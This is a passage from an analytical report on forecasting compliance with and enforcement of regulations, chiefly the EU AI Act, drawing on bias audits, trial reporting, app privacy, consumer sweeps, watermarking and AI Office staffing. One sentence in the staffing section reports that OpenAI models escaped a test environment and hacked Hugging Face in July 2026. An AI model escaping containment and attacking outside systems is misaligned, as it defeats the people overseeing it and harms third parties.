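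The published audits are also a poor guide to the unpublished ones. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them, because a bad audit could help someone sue. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

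The regulator did not do much better than the students. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

One company can account for several of the 17 instances, and the auditors called them only potential breaches, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The figures are better evidence about detection, because the city found at most one in 17 of the problems that a second team found in the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had particular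 trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to a summary republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

New York City has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

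### Results of clinical trials

Outsiders can measure compliance much better when the facts that decide a law's scope are public. In the United States, the sponsor of a covered clinical trial must post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government registry. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains that the deadline is 12 months after researchers collect the final data for the trial's main outcome. Whether the law covers a trial depends mainly on facts in the registry, such as the type of study and the product it tests.

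DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials on the registry whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time and 2,686 (64%) by the time of the study. The answer to a forecasting question about compliance could therefore differ by 23 percentage points depending on whether late reports count. The other 1,523 trials had no results on the registry, which is public and names the organisation responsible for each trial.

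The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but had fined none when the study appeared. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect. DeVito and colleagues found that compliance had not improved since July 2018. This is consistent with sponsors noticing that nothing happened to those who missed the deadline, although the study could not test their reasons.

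Drug companies did better than universities at reporting trial results, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. A sponsor that reports results every month can assign the work to a permanent team, whereas a university researcher may do it once and then change jobs. Large AI providers resemble the experienced sponsors in this respect, especially if they release several models a year.

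A forecaster could easily take the wrong denominator from other studies of trial reporting. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results in the registry for 46% of 1,091 trials. This figure does not measure legal compliance, because the sample was not limited to trials the law covers. The reporting duty does not cover most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

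Far more trials can fall short of good practice than break the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020, 1,468 overdue trials sponsored by 30 British universities had no results in the registry. All 1,468 fell short of the World Health Organization's standard for good practice, but the tracker the researchers used counted only four as breaches of US law. That count was out of date because the tracker did not yet reflect a February 2020 US court ruling that the reporting duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017.

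### Children's apps

The US law on children's online privacy, known as COPPA, requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. An app's store page doesn't show whether the app complies, but researchers can test it. In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Reyes and colleagues (2018) ran 5,855 popular free Android apps on phones modified to record what data each app read and where it sent it. A program tapped the screen in place of a child. Since it could not give a parent's consent, any transmission that needed consent was a likely breach.

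More than half of the apps were potentially in breach, mostly because of advertising and analytics code from other companies. About 5% of the apps sent a child's location or contact details without consent, and 19% sent identifiers or other personal data through code whose own terms banned its use in children's apps. Many suppliers offered a child-safe setting, but most developers either left it off or set it incorrectly.

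US regulators had approved several industry schemes that certify children's services, but the certified apps were not clearly better than the rest. This is another reason not to count signatories of the AI Act's Code of Practice as compliant.

Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!*, later examined 20,195 apps and found tracking code in 81% of those designed for children. The two studies cannot show a trend, because an app can contain tracking code without sending any data, and Google's store rules restrict such code more tightly than the law does. But there is no sign in the later figure that the problem had gone away, even though the Federal Trade Commission and New York had obtained $170 million from YouTube in 2019 over children's data. Developers of small free games may reasonably doubt that a regulator will ever pursue them.

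The law's scope is harder to avoid than that of Local Law 144, because a regulator can look at an app's features, such as cartoon characters, and reject the developer's description of its audience. Reyes and colleagues also chose apps that developers had entered in Google's programme for families, so these companies had already said that children were among their users.

### Consumer-protection sweeps

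In the EU, national consumer authorities run "sweeps", in which they check many websites at about the same time against a shared checklist. The rules cover almost any business that sells to consumers, so the compliance rate can be calculated over all the websites checked. The authorities also have the power to act on what they find.

In June 2013, national consumer authorities in Europe checked 552 websites selling flights and accommodation. They found 382 in breach of consumer law, for faults such as missing contact details or optional extras that customers had to opt out of. By April 2014, according to the European Commission, traders had corrected 173 of those websites, and the other 209 faced further proceedings.

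unprompted rate = (552 − 382) / 552 = 31%  
correction rate = 173 / 382 = 45%  
compliance after ten months = (170 + 173) / 552 = 62%

The correction rate is close to the 42% that noyb reported for its letters about cookie banners, and less than half of the 96% in the UK regulator's cookie campaign. The rate would probably have risen as the remaining proceedings ended. Some of the travel websites also had more to lose from making corrections, because an extra that customers must decline earns money and a page of contact details does not.

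In a later sweep, reported by the Commission in January 2023, authorities checked 399 online shops for three manipulative designs: fake countdown timers, layouts that steered customers towards a purchase or subscription, and hidden information. They found at least one on 148 websites (37%). The 63% pass rate was higher than that of the travel websites, but it does not show that traders had become more law-abiding, because the travel websites were checked against a broader list.

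### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it came from AI. The mark can be metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content and is easy to remove, or an invisible watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself.

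The duty began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *Watermarking* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, provide a baseline from before the duty applied. They generated images with 50 widely used systems, then inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read each provider's documentation. They found marks in 19 systems (38%). Five of those marked only some of their images, which leaves 14 systems (28%) with no known gap. Some providers may also have used watermarks that no public tool could detect.

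Systems marked their images much more often when their provider had also built the underlying model. Eight of these ten systems did so, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of the 40 were small apps built on someone else's model, and watermarks in the original model often did not carry over to apps that used it.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurement in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026 they made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable signals in 15, which came from nine of the tools. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark.

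Most of the rise from 38% to 90% comes from the choice of tools rather than the law. The fairer comparison is with the integrated systems in the earlier study, where the rate was already eight out of ten. Five of the nine tools that passed in September (those of OpenAI, Google, Adobe, xAI and Runway) had also marked their images in the earlier study. Two more, Kling and HappyHorse, used a metadata field labelled "AIGC", which probably reflects China's own marking rules. Luma's missing marks did not prove a breach, since an older system still had more than two months to comply.

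The figure also measures only whether a mark exists, while Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Of the 17 files, 88% formally complied, but the researchers could detect Google's SynthID, an invisible watermark, in only four (24%). When they uploaded the files to social networks and downloaded what they could, SynthID survived, but most of the other original signals appeared to have gone. The tools may have missed other invisible watermarks, so 24% is a lower bound.

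People also need a way to read the marks. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of 13 companies in August 2026. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the others' detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. In the EU, companies with older systems still had time to comply, but a Californian law on AI transparency already required large providers to offer a detector. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that by 2 December companies were still struggling to let the public check AI-written text.

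Article 50 does not guarantee better measurements. As *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out, it does not require providers to test their marks under a shared method or submit them to an independent audit. Researchers also need access to detectors that the providers control.

A second duty in Article 50 has the same flaw as Local Law 144. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 43 deepfakes in posts on subjects such as war and elections, and only 14 had a platform label. An unlabelled deepfake may come from a political campaign that broke the law or from an exempt private individual, and it is often impossible to tell which from the post.

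A separate ban shows how companies at the edge of the market respond. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the most popular "nudifier" websites were still accessible in at least two EU countries that day. Access alone does not prove a breach, because a website with adequate safeguards may stay on the market.

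The researchers therefore also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to the ten most popular sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), eight removed some of her clothing, and the only safeguard was a box for confirming consent. Because the woman was not real, the test did not itself produce an illegal image, but it is strong evidence that the sites would have accepted a photo of a real woman. The large AI providers differ from these sites because they have known addresses, EU customers and money to lose.

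### Scope, visibility and penalties

| Duty | Measured rate | Who decides whether it applies | Can outsiders see a breach? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing bias audits | 5% of all employers sampled | The employer, in practice | No | No known fine by mid-2025 |
| Reporting trial results | 41% on time, 64% eventually | Legal criteria applied to mostly public facts | Yes | None by the 2020 study |
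| Protecting children's data in apps | Under half with no potential breach | The developer at first, but regulators can disagree | With technical tests | Large sums from a few companies |
| Consumer law on travel websites | 31% before contact, 62% after | Legal criteria that cover nearly all traders | Usually | Further proceedings over 209 websites |
| Marking AI output | Nine of ten popular tools | Legal criteria that cover nearly all generators | Partly, since some watermarks are secret | None known by early December 2026 |

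Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since the duties also differ in cost. Visibility is not enough by itself, since more than a third of trial results were still missing even though anyone could see which sponsors were late. Nobody had yet been fined for breaching the duty with the highest rate, but several large companies had adopted marking before the law required it.

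Trial reporting is the closest of the five to the AI Act's training-data summary, because both require an identifiable organisation to publish a document by a known date. It suggests a much lower rate than the DSA audits, 96% of which were published on schedule. But many trial sponsors were small and inexperienced, while the audited services are all large. A forecaster could start with an estimate near 96% for large AI providers and between 41% and 64% for small ones.

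Local Law 144 matters more for the frontier-risk duties. Providers calculate their own training compute, so if a company is missing from the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, outsiders may not know whether its models are below the compute threshold or it failed to notify the Commission. The AI Office has an advantage over New York's regulator because it can demand the compute figures and the Commission can designate a model itself. Until the Commission does so, a forecaster should leave companies of unknown status out of the compliance rate and report how many there are.

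## Regulator staff, budgets and willingness to act

How often the AI Office uses its powers over model providers depends on how many staff it has and how willing the Commission is to open cases. A forecaster should estimate the two separately, because extra staff will not speed up enforcement if the Commission is unwilling to act.

### The AI Office's staff and money

Press reports often give the size of one part of the AI Office as if it were the whole. Henna Virkkunen put the total at more than 140 staff in a 2026 reply to the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Only about half of them work in enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, four of which work on subjects such as robotics, innovation and health. The other two, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, had 71 staff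 between them when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The AI Safety unit evaluates models. Stan said in July 2026 that it had 36 staff, while Virkkunen replied that it had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds. The New York Times also counted about 40 in September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The difference is too small to affect a forecast. Mistaking the unit for the whole enforcement staff matters more. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) does this when it describes the 36 as the EU's entire team.

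The EU's AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that the office had about 85 staff around the end of that year, some 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024) gave the end of 2025 as the date for reaching about 140. The office had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025.

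Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes why the office has had trouble hiring. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens, and some accept other jobs during the months that hiring takes. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment until the summer of 2026.

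The next staff increase is due in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units during that year, if the budget allows. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people as part of a team introduced in July 2026. These are probably the same posts, so a forecaster should not count them twice or assume they were already filled.

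If Voss's figure of 30 and the later figure of 71 cover the same work, the enforcement staff grew by about 26 people a year. At that pace it would reach about 108 by the end of 2027, close to the 111 it would have if the Commission filled every post.

Money is a constraint too. Kroet reported in early 2024 that the Commission was not counting on extra funds for the office in the EU's budget plan, which runs to 2027. Transformer puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, using a figure from the think tank Center for Future Generations.

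Outside experts add some capacity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI by September. The panel and ENISA can supply evidence, but only the Commission can use it to bring a case.

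### How other regulators compare

| Body | Total staff | Staff closest to enforcing or testing | Funding | Date of staff figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 | 71 in two enforcement units | €46.5 million | 2026 |
| Commission's platform team | Over 100 planned, about 60 recruits sought later | – | Includes a yearly fee from platforms | 2024 and 2025 |
| Irish data protection authority | 175 | 148 | €19.1 million a year | 2021 |
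| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 | About 90 technical staff | £100 million at launch | August 2025 |

(A dash marks a missing figure.)

The figures for the platform team, which enforces the DSA, are hiring plans. Kroet's figure of more than 100 also covers staff for the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The figure of 60 recruits comes from the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the Digital Services Act Enforcement Team* (2025), and some of those recruits may have replaced people who left. Together, the two figures give a rough upper figure of 160. The Commission's document also describes the supervisory fee, which gives the team a source of income that the AI Office lacks.

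Ireland's data protection authority supervises many of the large US technology companies under the GDPR. The figures on its resources come from the European Data Protection Board's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2021). They are old, but the document also includes the authority's case counts, which help in estimating how much work a case takes.

The UK institute tests advanced models but enforces no law. Voss wrote that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, apparently comparing the institute's entire staff, then more than 150, with the 30 people implementing the AI Act. The UK is probably still ahead in technical staff. It can hire people of nearly any nationality and pay more than the usual civil service rates.

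Critics have proposed staffing targets for the AI Office. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Voss asked for more than 200 people working on the Act, and the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forecasters still have to estimate how many cases the present staff can handle, because the targets do not show this.

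### How many cases 71 people can run

Dividing staff by the staff-years that a major case takes gives the number of cases a regulator can finish each year. Multiplying that by the length of a case gives the number it can have open at once:

cases finished per year = staff × share of time on model cases / staff-years per case  
cases open at once = cases finished per year × years per case

With 71 staff, half their time on model cases and ten staff-years per case:

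cases finished per year = 71 × 0.5 / 10 = 3.6  
cases open at once = 3.6 × 2 = about 7

Of these figures, only the 71 is published, and the half is a guess. The compliance unit also enforces rules on AI systems, including those built into very large platforms. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) was seeking an assistant to help recruit staff for that work. The safety unit has to develop testing methods as well as use them.

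Ten staff-years means a team of five for two years, which is roughly how long the Commission's three DSA fines took. DSA staffing gives a rough check on the team's size. KPMG counted 15 information requests that had led to formal investigations by January 2026. If that means about 15 investigations, and half of a platform team of 100 to 160 people worked on them, each had 3.3 to 5.3 people on average. The teams would have been larger if fewer than 15 investigations were open at once.

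The Irish figures are less helpful. By May 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect, the Irish authority had closed 12 investigations that it had started itself, with 66 more pending. A staff of 148 over three years is 444 staff-years, or 37 per closed investigation, but the staff also resolved 14,500 complaints in that time. If investigations took only a quarter of the staff's time, and the pending ones were half finished on average, each would need about 2.5 staff-years (111 / 45). The Irish record is therefore compatible with ten staff-years per investigation, and with much lower or higher numbers.

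The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cases finished per year | Cases open at once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 3.6 | 7 |
| 36 staff, the lowest figure for the safety unit alone | 1.8 | 4 |
| 111 staff, after full hiring in 2027 | 5.6 | 11 |
| A quarter of staff time on model cases | 1.8 | 4 |
| Three quarters of staff time on model cases | 5.3 | 11 |
| 5 staff-years per case | 7.1 | 14 |
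| 20 staff-years per case | 1.8 | 4 |
| Three years per case, same total work | 3.6 | 11 |

The last row shows that the number of open cases is a poor measure of output, because slower work leaves more cases open without finishing any more. If the assumptions about staff, time and effort were all wrong in the same direction, the number of open cases could be as low as one or as high as 33.

Even so, the estimate is good enough for a near-term forecast. In early December 2026 the Commission was considering proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and two cases would need about ten people, so a lack of staff is unlikely to prevent the first cases. Staffing would matter if the Commission wanted to pursue a large share of the more than 30 providers that received information requests, since seven open cases would cover less than a quarter of them.

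Information requests need far fewer people. If reading and following up each reply takes four staff-weeks, 30 replies take 120 staff-weeks, or less than three staff-years. A forecaster can therefore assume the office will contact nearly every large provider about duties it can check on paper, such as the training-data summary. For the frontier-risk duties, however, the office may have to evaluate a model to find out whether anything is wrong.

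### Is a lack of resources the real limit?

National data protection authorities have long asked for more money and staff. In the European Data Protection Board's survey, 82% called their budget insufficient and 86% wanted more staff. Regulators have an interest in giving these answers, but the answers also reflected a real workload. The Dutch authority added that a lack of resources had kept it from handling every complaint promptly and to a satisfactory standard.

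noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) disputes the explanation. The Dutch authority's budget rose 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and in 2023 it imposed €1.98 million in fines on a budget of almost €37 million. noyb concludes that authorities lack the political will to confront large technology companies.

The Dutch figures show that a bigger budget need not produce more fines. They are weaker evidence that money makes no difference, because an authority can spend it on answering complaints and advising companies. noyb's figures for fines also stop in 2023, while its budget comparison runs to 2024. An investigator hired in 2022 might not have finished a large case before the figures for fines end.

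Comparisons between countries also give no evidence that larger budgets lead to more fines. The five authorities that noyb found most likely to end a case with a fine were those of Slovakia, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece and Croatia. All had budgets below €3 million in 2021, according to the European Data Protection Board's figures. The six least likely to fine, including the Dutch, French and Irish authorities, had between €3.8 million and €26.3 million. Authorities in bigger or richer countries may receive more complaints and harder cases, so this pattern does not show that larger budgets make regulators lenient. But the GDPR record gives little support for expecting the AI Office's fines to rise in line with its staff.

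The law itself sometimes limits enforcement in ways that more investigators would not change. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Uuk's summary of the New York Times report describes this as a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### A likely small penalty or an unlikely large one

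A regulator can also achieve more with limited resources if companies expect it to act. A company that considers only expected cost would treat a 2% chance of a €300 million fine the same as a certain fine of €6 million, because the expected cost of each is €6 million.

Compliance elsewhere suggests that companies respond more to the chance of enforcement than to the maximum penalty. US sponsors of clinical trials faced large daily fines that the FDA had never imposed, and only 41% of results arrived on time. In the UK cookie campaign, the regulator contacted every failing website, and 96% of them then passed. Changing a cookie banner is much easier than preparing trial results, so enforcement does not explain the whole difference.

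Visible fines may influence companies other than the one fined. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said even fines against other organisations would affect their company. These are opinions, so they don't prove the claim in noyb's heading, "more fines = more compliance". But there are few large AI providers and they watch each other closely, so a single decision could affect most of them.

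### Whether the Commission wants to act

A regulator's willingness to act can matter even when it has done the work, as a case against Meta shows. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) describes how the Irish authority proposed to accept Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to process their data for personalised advertising. Other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish authority, which then fined Meta €390 million. The Irish position was a lenient reading of the law, and more staff would not have changed it.

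noyb says that almost 40% of the value of all GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023 came from its own litigation, including nearly €1.6 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta after the Board stepped in. It adds that not much would be left of the Irish total without those cases. That is an exaggeration. Its own average of €475.9 million a year comes to almost €2.9 billion over six years, which leaves about €1.3 billion.

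Under the GDPR, other authorities could overrule a regulator that was reluctant to act. The Commission's willingness to act on general-purpose AI models matters more, because no other regulator can overrule it.

In the first year, the AI Office chose to cooperate with AI providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, calls its approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". Even the information requests that followed in August went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen's summary of an Agence Europe report.

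The Commission's tone changed in September, after several incidents involving AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. The Commission's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the formal proceedings it was considering by December, are better evidence of its willingness to act than his remarks.

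The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings, against X, in December 2023, about four months after the duties of the largest platforms began. If it opens an AI Act case around the end of 2026, it will have acted about as quickly after gaining its powers. But the incidents probably sped up the change of tone, and a year without new ones could make the Commission less willing to act.

Voss, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was still "not on the level" he wanted. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups also urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

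The United States government pushes against EU enforcement. Many of the most advanced models come from American companies, and EU fines on US technology companies have annoyed President Donald Trump, as ABC News reported. Virkkunen acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI regulation but said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Some hesitation also comes from within Europe, where fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation.

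US pressure did not stop the Commission from fining X under the DSA. Its two larger DSA fines were against the Chinese-owned marketplaces Temu and AliExpress, which is consistent with caution towards the United States. But three fines for different breaches cannot establish whether the Commission is being cautious, and outsiders do not see the cases that it delays or decides not to open.

A forecaster can keep resources and willingness apart by multiplying two probabilities:

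chance of a formal case = chance that a team is available × chance that the Commission chooses to act

Suppose a provider has a serious, documented problem. There is a 90% chance that the AI Office has a team free and a 60% chance that the Commission wants to open a case, so the chance of a case is 54%. Hiring enough staff to guarantee a free team would raise that to 60%, while increasing the Commission's willingness to 90% would raise it to 81%. These numbers are invented, but the throughput estimate suggests that willingness is the main uncertainty for the first few cases.

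Political pressure should lower the forecast for fines and market restrictions more than the forecast for information requests, which provoke less conflict. It could also lengthen cases, so the forecaster should allow for a late decision or no decision at all.

### Delays in naming national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on finished AI systems. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, but many were late. *EU AI Act Implementation* reports that France published only a draft list that September. By March 2026, eight of the 27 member states had notified their contact points, according to The Machine Herald (2026). An AI model writes that site's articles, so the count is less certain than an official one.

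These delays matter much less for general-purpose models because, as Zhou explains, only the AI Office enforces the rules for them. A provider must provide the same training-data summary whether or not its customers live in a country with a working authority. National delays could still take up some of the AI Office's time, since it supports national authorities.

National authorities matter more for forecasts about small companies that build on other providers' models. A national authority is usually responsible for acting against an image app that fails to mark its output as AI-generated, and if the country has not named one, nobody there can act on a complaint. Enforcement of the marking duty is therefore likely to be weaker against small apps than against OpenAI or Google, whose own systems the AI Office supervises.

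## Complaints and which breaches they bring to light

A regulator can open a case only if it learns of a possible breach. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress finds out what government agencies do wrong. In a "police patrol", Congress itself checks a sample of an agency's work for violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to report violations, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who seldom patrol are not neglecting their job, because alarms take less of their time and effort and direct them to the violations voters care about.

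The distinction between patrols and alarms also applies to regulators. The UK's check of 1,000 websites for cookie breaches and the EU's consumer sweeps were patrols. Data protection authorities rely more on alarms, because the GDPR lets people complain and requires the authority to deal with their complaints. A patrol of randomly chosen companies gives a compliance rate, which complaints can't provide because they come only from people who noticed a breach, minded it and had somewhere to report it.

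### Fines per complaint

From official statistics for 2018 to 2023, noyb calculated that on average 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine. These cases include investigations the authorities started themselves.

| Authority | Share of cases that ended in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% |
| Cyprus | 3.12% |
| Ireland | 0.26% |
| Poland | 0.18% |
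| France | 0.10% |
| Netherlands | 0.03% |

The Slovak fine rate is 228 times the Dutch one. Companies in the two countries can hardly differ that much, so the authorities probably differ both in what they record as a case and in how readily they fine. An authority that logs every email from the public will have a much lower fine rate than one that logs only formal complaints.

In Spain, people made 15,128 complaints in 2022 and the authority issued 378 fines, equal to 2.5% of that year's complaints. Many of those fines must have come from complaints made in earlier years, so the figure is only a rough guide to the chance that a complaint leads to a fine. noyb contrasts it with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of Spain that year, but a speed camera, like a patrol, detects offences without anyone having to complain. It records the offence, the evidence and the number plate at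 once. The number of tickets also doesn't show how many speeding drivers were not caught.

National regulators under the DSA have similar figures. Germany's DSA coordinator received 2,033 complaints in 2025. These led to 26 proceedings, again 1.3% of complaints, and no fines, according to PPC Land (2026).

### What happens to the other complaints

The German regulator explains that it opens proceedings only when a complaint contains enough evidence and concerns a company under its supervision. It forwarded 255 of the complaints to other EU countries, 237 of them to Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters. It also combines similar complaints into one case. Before it can issue a formal order, it must hear the company and give it a chance to fix the problem. Ten of the 26 proceedings had closed by the end of the year because the company had fixed the problem. The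 regulator's head, Johannes Heidelberger, wrote that enforcement was still at an early stage and that results would "require a long breath". The regulator had also filled only about a third of the posts legislators had expected it to need.

Most of the complaints concerned very large platforms based in Ireland. If "most" means more than half, at most 1,016 complaints could have concerned companies under German supervision. The 26 proceedings would then be at least 2.6% of those complaints, which is still low but double the rate for all complaints.

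A similar explanation fits part of the GDPR record, where a complaint can end without a fine because the company finally sends the data or deletes it.

An invented example shows how much these steps can matter. An authority receives 1,000 complaints, of which 150 should have gone to another regulator and 450 describe no breach. The other 400 are justified but concern only 100 companies, with four complaints about each. The authority contacts all 100 companies and fines 13. The other 87 correct the fault.

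fines per complaint = 13 / 1,000 = 1.3%  
share of offending companies fined = 13 / 100 = 13%

The authority in this example acted on every justified complaint and still has noyb's average fine rate. As in the restaurant example, very different compliance rates can produce the same fine rate. Among 10,000 companies, compliance would be 99% if those 100 were the only offenders, and 50% if another 4,900 broke the law without anyone complaining.

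noyb's own account is less forgiving. It says that most of its cases drag on for years before the authority settles them or throws them out, and that authorities could deal with plain breaches, such as an unanswered access request, by a standard procedure. The second point is hard to answer, since someone who complains about an unanswered request can attach the request and its date. The low fine rate is therefore fair evidence of lenient or slow enforcement, even though a forecaster can't turn it into a compliance rate.

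### Organised complainants

Most people who complain do so only once and without a lawyer. A campaign group can choose its targets, gather technical evidence and go to court if the authority does nothing, as noyb did over its complaint about Spotify. The group attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines, almost 40%, to its litigation.

Two decisions against Meta make up nearly all of the fines linked to noyb's complaints. The Irish authority fined the company €1.2 billion over data transfers to the United States and €395 million over its use of personal data on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. noyb's complaints account for under 4% of the remaining fines. A single organised complainant can thus account for a large part of a law's biggest penalties but have little to do with most of its fines.

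Complainants also influence which duties authorities enforce. Nearly all the entries in noyb's list of fines from its complaints concern consent, tracking, access to data or transfers abroad. Outsiders can detect these breaches by using a service, inspecting its code or reading its terms. The exception is C-Planet, a Maltese company that leaked data on more than 330,000 voters. The authority discovered C-Planet's poor security and its failure to report the breach only after the leak had come to light. No entry concerns a missing internal risk assessment.

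An investigation can uncover breaches that the original complaint didn't mention. noyb and Privacy International complained that the advertising company Criteo gave people no adequate way to withdraw consent. The French authority widened the investigation and also found faults in how Criteo handled access and deletion requests, but it had needed a complaint from outside to start looking at the company.

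### Delay, and what the new GDPR procedure changes

noyb's list gives filing dates for several complaints, so it is possible to work out how long they took.

| Company | Authority | Complaint | Fine | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland | May 2018 | January 2023, €395 million | 56 |
| Criteo | France | December 2018 | June 2023, €40 million | 54 |
| Spotify | Sweden | January 2019 | June 2023, €5 million | 53 |
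| Netflix | Netherlands | January 2019 | December 2024, €4.75 million | 71 |
| Condé Nast | France | December 2019 | November 2025, €750,000 | 71 |
| Fnac Darty | France | September 2023 | October 2026, €7 million | 37 |

These six took an average of 57 months. Some were quicker. For example, the French authority fined Google €50 million in 2019 over a complaint made the year before. noyb also picks difficult cases against large companies, so the average does not represent ordinary complaints.

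The EU has adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. It sets common rules for deciding whether a complaint is admissible, which used to vary between countries (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). Under the political agreement of June 2025, authorities have 12 months to conclude a simple case. They have 15 months for a complex one and can extend that once by up to 12 months (Mondaq, 2025). The authority in charge must also send the others an early summary of the main issues, so that disagreements surface before it drafts a decision.

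All six cases in the table took longer than the 27-month maximum. But the law firm Matheson notes that the regulation covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027, which excludes the existing backlog and all domestic complaints. If the period runs from roughly the date of the complaint, the first extended cases will be due in mid-2029. GDPR fines could therefore rise around 2028 and 2029 because authorities are finishing cases sooner, and such a rise would not be evidence that companies had become less compliant.

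The regulation does not apply to the AI Act. The Commission's procedural rules for model providers limit how long it has to impose a fine, but set no deadline for acting on a complaint. Complainants do avoid one source of delay, because the Commission does not have to wait for an authority in another country.

### Four ways to alert the AI Office

On its page about national authorities, the European Commission calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcing the Act. That is true of finished AI systems, which anyone may complain about to a national authority or, for systems that the AI Office supervises, through a public online form. But the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain all the duties of model providers except notification. For example, a photographer who thinks a provider's training-data summary is inadequate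 can't use the tool to complain.

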